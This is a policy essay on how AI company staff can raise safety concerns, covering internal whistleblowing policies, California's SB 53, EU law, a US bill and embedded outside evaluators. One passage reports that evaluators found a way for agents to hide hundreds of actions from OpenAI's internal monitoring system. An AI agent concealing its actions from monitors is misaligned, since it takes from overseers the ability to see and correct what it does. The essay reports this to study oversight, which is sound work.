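*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes adapting the NRC's process for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks. A panel, perhaps drawn from the project's internal auditors, would settle technical objections, and a go-between could hide the objector's identity. A private company could adopt most of this without a new law. It could also let the objector approve the summary of their concern and choose one panel member.

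It would have to work much faster, because the engineer had a week and the NRC allows itself more than six months. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that any member of the technical staff should be able to stop a model's training at once, with increasingly senior approval needed to prolong the halt. Toyota similarly lets its production workers stop the line by pulling a cord. A similar rule for launches would suit a four-day test well. It could also be expensive if staff used it carelessly or for sabotage, which is why longer halts would need approval.

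The waiver for pilots would be harder to copy, because it depends on a regulator. The FAA can take away a pilot's licence, so pilots value its promise not to do so. An AI engineer has no licence to lose, and no regulator can promise that her manager will give her a good review. Her company could at least promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report within 10 days. This would help the colleague who tested the wrong version more than it would help her.

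Pilots also share charts, airports and procedures, so one crew's mistake is a useful warning to every other airline. AI companies run different tests and keep many details secret, but some lessons would still be easy to share. For example, a company could disclose, without revealing how its model works, that it tested an earlier version than the one it released. Other companies could then check their records for the same mistake.

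NASA's system for pilots receives a huge number of reports of minor incidents, which reveal patterns and make each author harder to identify. If an AI company received 50 reports a year and only one in 280 justified an alert, it would issue an alert about every five and a half years. A system shared by several companies would receive more reports and make their authors harder to identify.

A better model for a single company may be the smaller system that NASA set up for its own staff after the Challenger disaster. The system had received at least 808 reports by 2020, or almost 25 a year. A contractor removes the names from each report, and safety officials can then investigate. According to Project On Government Oversight, NASA closes a case only when it has finished the repairs, which usually takes nine to 18 months for less urgent problems.

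## Company policies and laws that cover AI staff

Staff at AI companies have no system like those that American agencies run for pilots, nuclear regulators and diplomats. If the engineer reports the mis-run safety test, her protection depends on her employer's policy and the law where she works. At a few companies, she may also be able to talk to outside evaluators who work in the building.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

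OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders had complained a few months earlier that the company's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent reports to regulators.

In a revised policy dated 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) invites staff to report any good-faith concern that its models or products could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include gaps in launch processes and failures to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The engineer's discovery would clearly count, even if nobody had broken a law.

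OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions. If that doesn't work, or they feel uncomfortable doing so, they can go to the Compliance department or use the company's Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Compliance can ask follow-up questions through the line without learning who wrote the report.

OpenAI treats reports of misconduct and reports about safety differently:

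| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What Compliance or another team examines | Whether someone broke a law or a policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, if possible | No stated time |
| News for the person who reported | Normally within 30 days | When the review ends |

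Compliance reviews a safety concern with technical experts and may pass it to senior managers, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the right people have already dealt with the concern. In the engineer's case, Compliance would probably discover that the head of the launch had signed without knowing which version her colleagues tested, and tell her. If the head of the launch already knew and had decided to go ahead, Compliance could close the case without judging whether that was wise. The engineer would then have had a hearing, as George Ball did on Vietnam, but nobody would have repeated the test.

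This lighter process makes sense because compliance officers are seldom qualified to overrule a technical judgement, and a company that formally investigated every disagreement would get little done. But the engineer can get an investigation and a progress report within 30 days only by alleging misconduct. OpenAI counts a breach of its safety policies as misconduct only if it was intentional, so she would have to claim that somebody deliberately tested the wrong version or hid the mistake. That gives her a reason to turn a question about a test into an accusation, and Brown's survey suggests that people who accuse their seniors are treated worse.

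The policy protects an employee whose report turns out to be wrong, as long as she reasonably believed that the concern needed more attention. This matters for the engineer because a new run would probably show that the model was fine. The policy's definition of retaliation includes deliberately isolating someone but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The June review that called the engineer difficult to work with could be either retaliation or honest feedback.

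OpenAI also lists leaks to the media, mishandling restricted data and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. It dismissed the three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for reasons of this kind. Someone who collects evidence carelessly could therefore be protected for raising a concern and suspected of misconduct under the same policy.

Staff may report to any government authority, including Congress and the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. Inside the company, the policy gives them no right of appeal. Compliance can take a concern to the board's committee, but an employee who disagrees with Compliance's conclusion has no stated way to take it there herself. The policy also contains no promise to publish how many people use it or what happens to them.

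### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025 without being forced to by a scandal. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the policy partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the most serious risks from its models. Anthropic handled other kinds of wrongdoing under policies it had not made public.

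If the engineer worked at Anthropic, she would therefore need to know whether those rules required a test of the release version. She could report a breach if they did, but this policy might not cover her if they left room for judgement about three weeks of extra training. The rules also change, so a concern that counts as a breach under one version may not count under the next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after the first version.

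Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Staff can submit them anonymously through an outside firm, NAVEX. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, it goes to Anthropic's president instead. Because reports go straight to a founder, four layers of managers can't soften them along the way. But he is also responsible for the rules the company may have broken, and he may have approved the decision the engineer is questioning.

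Anthropic promised protection from retaliation and described such reports as legally protected, though AIWI asked which law it meant. AIWI's account does not mention a rule for mistaken reports or an appeal to the board. AIWI credits Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its reporting system, with internal and external reviews.

### Publishing a policy and showing that it works

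Other companies disclose less. In *AI Companies*, which compares six developers, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had revealed little beyond the existence of a policy. Google's general code of conduct does list ways to report problems and forbids retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Microsoft publishes a general code of business conduct, with a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Codes like these are mainly about broken rules, so an employee worried about a lawful but poorly tested model may not be able to tell whether they cover her.

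One company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, according to Transformer. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

A company can also easily have a good policy that its managers don't follow. AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, what changed as a result, and what later happened to the people who reported. None of the six companies did this when AIWI compared them. The request is reasonable. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54 per cent of which published some statistics about whistleblowing. Google ranked in the bottom three in an assessment of companies' reporting systems there.

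The most useful figure might be the share of people who leave within a year of making a safety report. Suppose 10 per cent of a company's staff leave in a normal year, compared with 20 per cent of those who made a report. If 50 people reported and ten left, chance alone would produce at least that many departures only about 2 per cent of the time. If ten people reported and two left, it would do so about 26 per cent of the time. A company with few reports would therefore have to combine several years of data to distinguish a real difference from chance. Even then, some of those who left may have been unhappy before they reported anything.

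Companies should also ask staff whether they know about the channel and trust it. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically found out when someone took training on how to report. An employee at that company would have had to reveal her interest in whistleblowing to learn the procedure.

Nobody knows yet how safe these channels are compared with going outside. AIWI notes that about 75 per cent of people with successful cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, had first raised the matter internally, while 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. The two figures cover different groups, so they can't show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. There is still reason to expect internal reporting to carry more risk, because an employer can't punish someone for a report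 it doesn't know about.

### Whether the law protects the engineer

A company can rewrite its policy or ignore it, so the law matters more when the two sides fall out. California and the European Union have laws that cover some AI staff, and Congress has been considering a bill since May 2025. The answer for the engineer depends on what the head of the launch knows. No court ruling settles the question, but these seem the likeliest answers from the wording of the laws:

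| Law | She reports what looks like an honest mistake | The head of the launch knows of the mistake and leaves the test marked as complete |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected only if the company had committed itself to testing the release version | Probably protected if the company then tells the public that it followed its safety rules |
| EU law | Probably protected if she works in the EU | Very probably protected if she works in the EU |
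| Proposed US law | Doubtful | Probably protected, if Congress passes it |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to Transformer, no individual AI company openly opposed SB 53, and Anthropic supported it. SB 53 defines employees more narrowly than SB 1047 did and sets a higher bar for what they can disclose.

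SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer works on safety tests, so she probably qualifies. A colleague who improves the model's code-writing might notice the same mistake but not qualify, and a contractor wouldn't qualify either.

She also has to have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

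- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The engineer would have trouble here because her test measures how much the model helps a person break into a network, and a person who directs the attack is arguably providing the human oversight. A model that taught thousands of criminals to attack hospitals might not meet this definition, whereas one that attacked the same hospitals by itself could. She also doesn't know that the model is dangerous, only that nobody has checked.

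Her second option is to report that the company has broken SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids materially misleading statements about whether they do. If the company had promised in its framework to test the version it releases, the launch would break the law, and her report would be protected. If it had promised only to test "as appropriate", she might have no case. A vague framework therefore makes a company harder to sue and gives its staff less protection.

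California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a manager or a government agency. The code-writing colleague could rely on it if the company had broken its framework. SB 53's narrow definition of employees therefore matters most when a danger involves no violation of the law.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not to journalists. Large developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also have an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and their responses with officers and directors every quarter. The board would eventually see a report like the engineer's even if Compliance had dismissed it, but by then the model would have been on sale for weeks, since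 she had seven days before the launch.

The rules on evidence may help an employee who is dismissed after reporting a safety concern. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the company says she broke a rule against sending test data outside the safety team, it would need good records of how it treated other people who did the same. In most disputes of this kind, outsiders lack those records.

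### EU law and the AI Office's reporting tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. It covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. They need reasonable grounds to believe their report is true, and they can go to a public authority without telling their employer first. If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, it has to prove it had another reason.

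The EU's AI Act extended these protections to breaches of the Act from August 2026. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce serious risks. Releasing a version that nobody has tested for hacking could breach that duty. An engineer in Paris or Dublin would not have to be certain of a breach to be protected. OpenAI accepts in the European appendix to its policy that the protection applies where it is unclear whether the company has complied with the law.

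She could also use the reporting tool launched in November 2025 by the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions. Going to the press is riskier because the directive protects public disclosure only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent or manifest.

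The main weakness of the European route is that most staff at frontier AI companies work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report about a model on sale in Europe, but if she is fired for it, she probably can't use European employment law to get her job back. Google DeepMind's staff in London are also outside the EU. Britain has its own 1998 law, which covers reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, whether or not the danger involves a breach of the law.

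### The US bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees of AI companies and independent contractors. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), they could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety.

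The bill might not cover the engineer's first message, because nobody had yet failed to respond to anything. She would have a better case once the executive had heard the warning and launched without a new run. Even then, the company's lawyers could argue that a missing test is not a specific danger. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, told Transformer that frameworks based on public health might also miss less familiar risks, such as an AI's power to persuade people.

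In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to widen the bill before passing it. They pointed out that almost nobody can prove a given dismissal was retaliation, and that other employees draw their own conclusions. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

Existing federal law offers some help in the meantime. The SEC protects people who report financial wrongdoing, and Transformer suggests that AI staff could sometimes frame their safety concerns that way. This should get easier once OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, because a false statement about safety tests could then mislead many investors. The protection is indirect, since an engineer who wants a test repeated would have to present the concern as a financial one.

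### Outside evaluators as a way to report

An employee can also report a safety concern to an evaluator the company has let in. Such evaluators used to have little chance to talk to staff. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time. They also found that the EU's code of practice provides for "appropriate" access without defining it.

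After the Hugging Face attack, evaluators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose summaries were often wrong or overconfident.

Random checks would probably miss the problem the engineer knows about, but the engineer could tell evaluators where to look. Suppose a launch depends on 200 test logs, one of which shows the wrong version. Evaluators who check 20 at random have a 10 per cent chance of opening that log, and they would still have to notice that the version was wrong.

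On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given METR what it called employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted text.

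According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic's staff can talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on similar risks. An engineer there could therefore mention the log file to an evaluator. METR could then open the file, ask the head of testing about it and publish what it found. It couldn't order a new run or save the engineer's job, but a manager would find it hard to drop a question that METR might publish.

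METR has already published a good deal about Anthropic. It reviewed two sections of the company's August 2026 risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is building three levels of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level, where it needs approval to publish.

OpenAI tried a more limited arrangement first. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI devices stayed in the building.

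The flaws the evaluators found included a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose independently what OpenAI removed from the summary. The pilot seems to have improved OpenAI's safeguards, but outsiders learned little about how serious the problems were.

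### Talking to evaluators at OpenAI

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI offered the groups access to unreleased models, code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed in September.

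Apollo's terms matter most for someone in the engineer's position. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who was not on the approved list therefore couldn't report a concern to Apollo without revealing herself to OpenAI.

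Zvi explains that Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo could still use a tip about the log file, since it could check the version number itself. The restriction would be a bigger obstacle if an executive had told the engineer, with no witnesses, that the launch date mattered more than the test. Apollo could then publish that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

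Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. She argued that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. The log file is an example, because the two engineers who saw the original warning read it in the team's chat. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company has the final say over much of what the evaluators examine.

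OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. The new terms are better than the summer pilot's in one respect, because Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its findings.

### The case for confidentiality

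Companies have reasons to worry about all these routes. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret. It forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, because its technology matters to American national security. A competitor or a hostile government could use a detailed account of how a model works. Executives also fear that employees who want to leak will call themselves whistleblowers.

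Evaluators add another risk. They may work for several companies at once or later take a job with a rival, and their own security may be weaker than the developer's. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes that nothing sensitive was obtained, but a company about to give it an office could reasonably worry about another breach.

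Critics answer that most of the information they want is not secret in this sense. As AIWI points out, a reporting policy describes procedures and rights. A competitor gains nothing from knowing that a company received 30 safety reports last year. The engineer's warning is hardly more sensitive, since she does not need to explain how the model works to say that her colleagues tested a version from early March and that the company trained it for another three weeks.

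The two sides have a harder disagreement when the secret itself creates the risk. In a Reuters report carried by CNA, a person familiar with past dealings with the companies said that information they might regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. For example, if a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read, nobody can properly assess that risk from a summary that leaves out the design. Even METR can't look at model architecture under its agreement with Anthropic.

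Confidentiality is a much better argument against publishing such a design than against showing it to a regulator, a board member or an evaluator who has promised to protect it. American law partly makes this distinction. Since 2016 it has shielded people from trade secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But the engineer can't count on that protection if the company broke no law by releasing an untested model.
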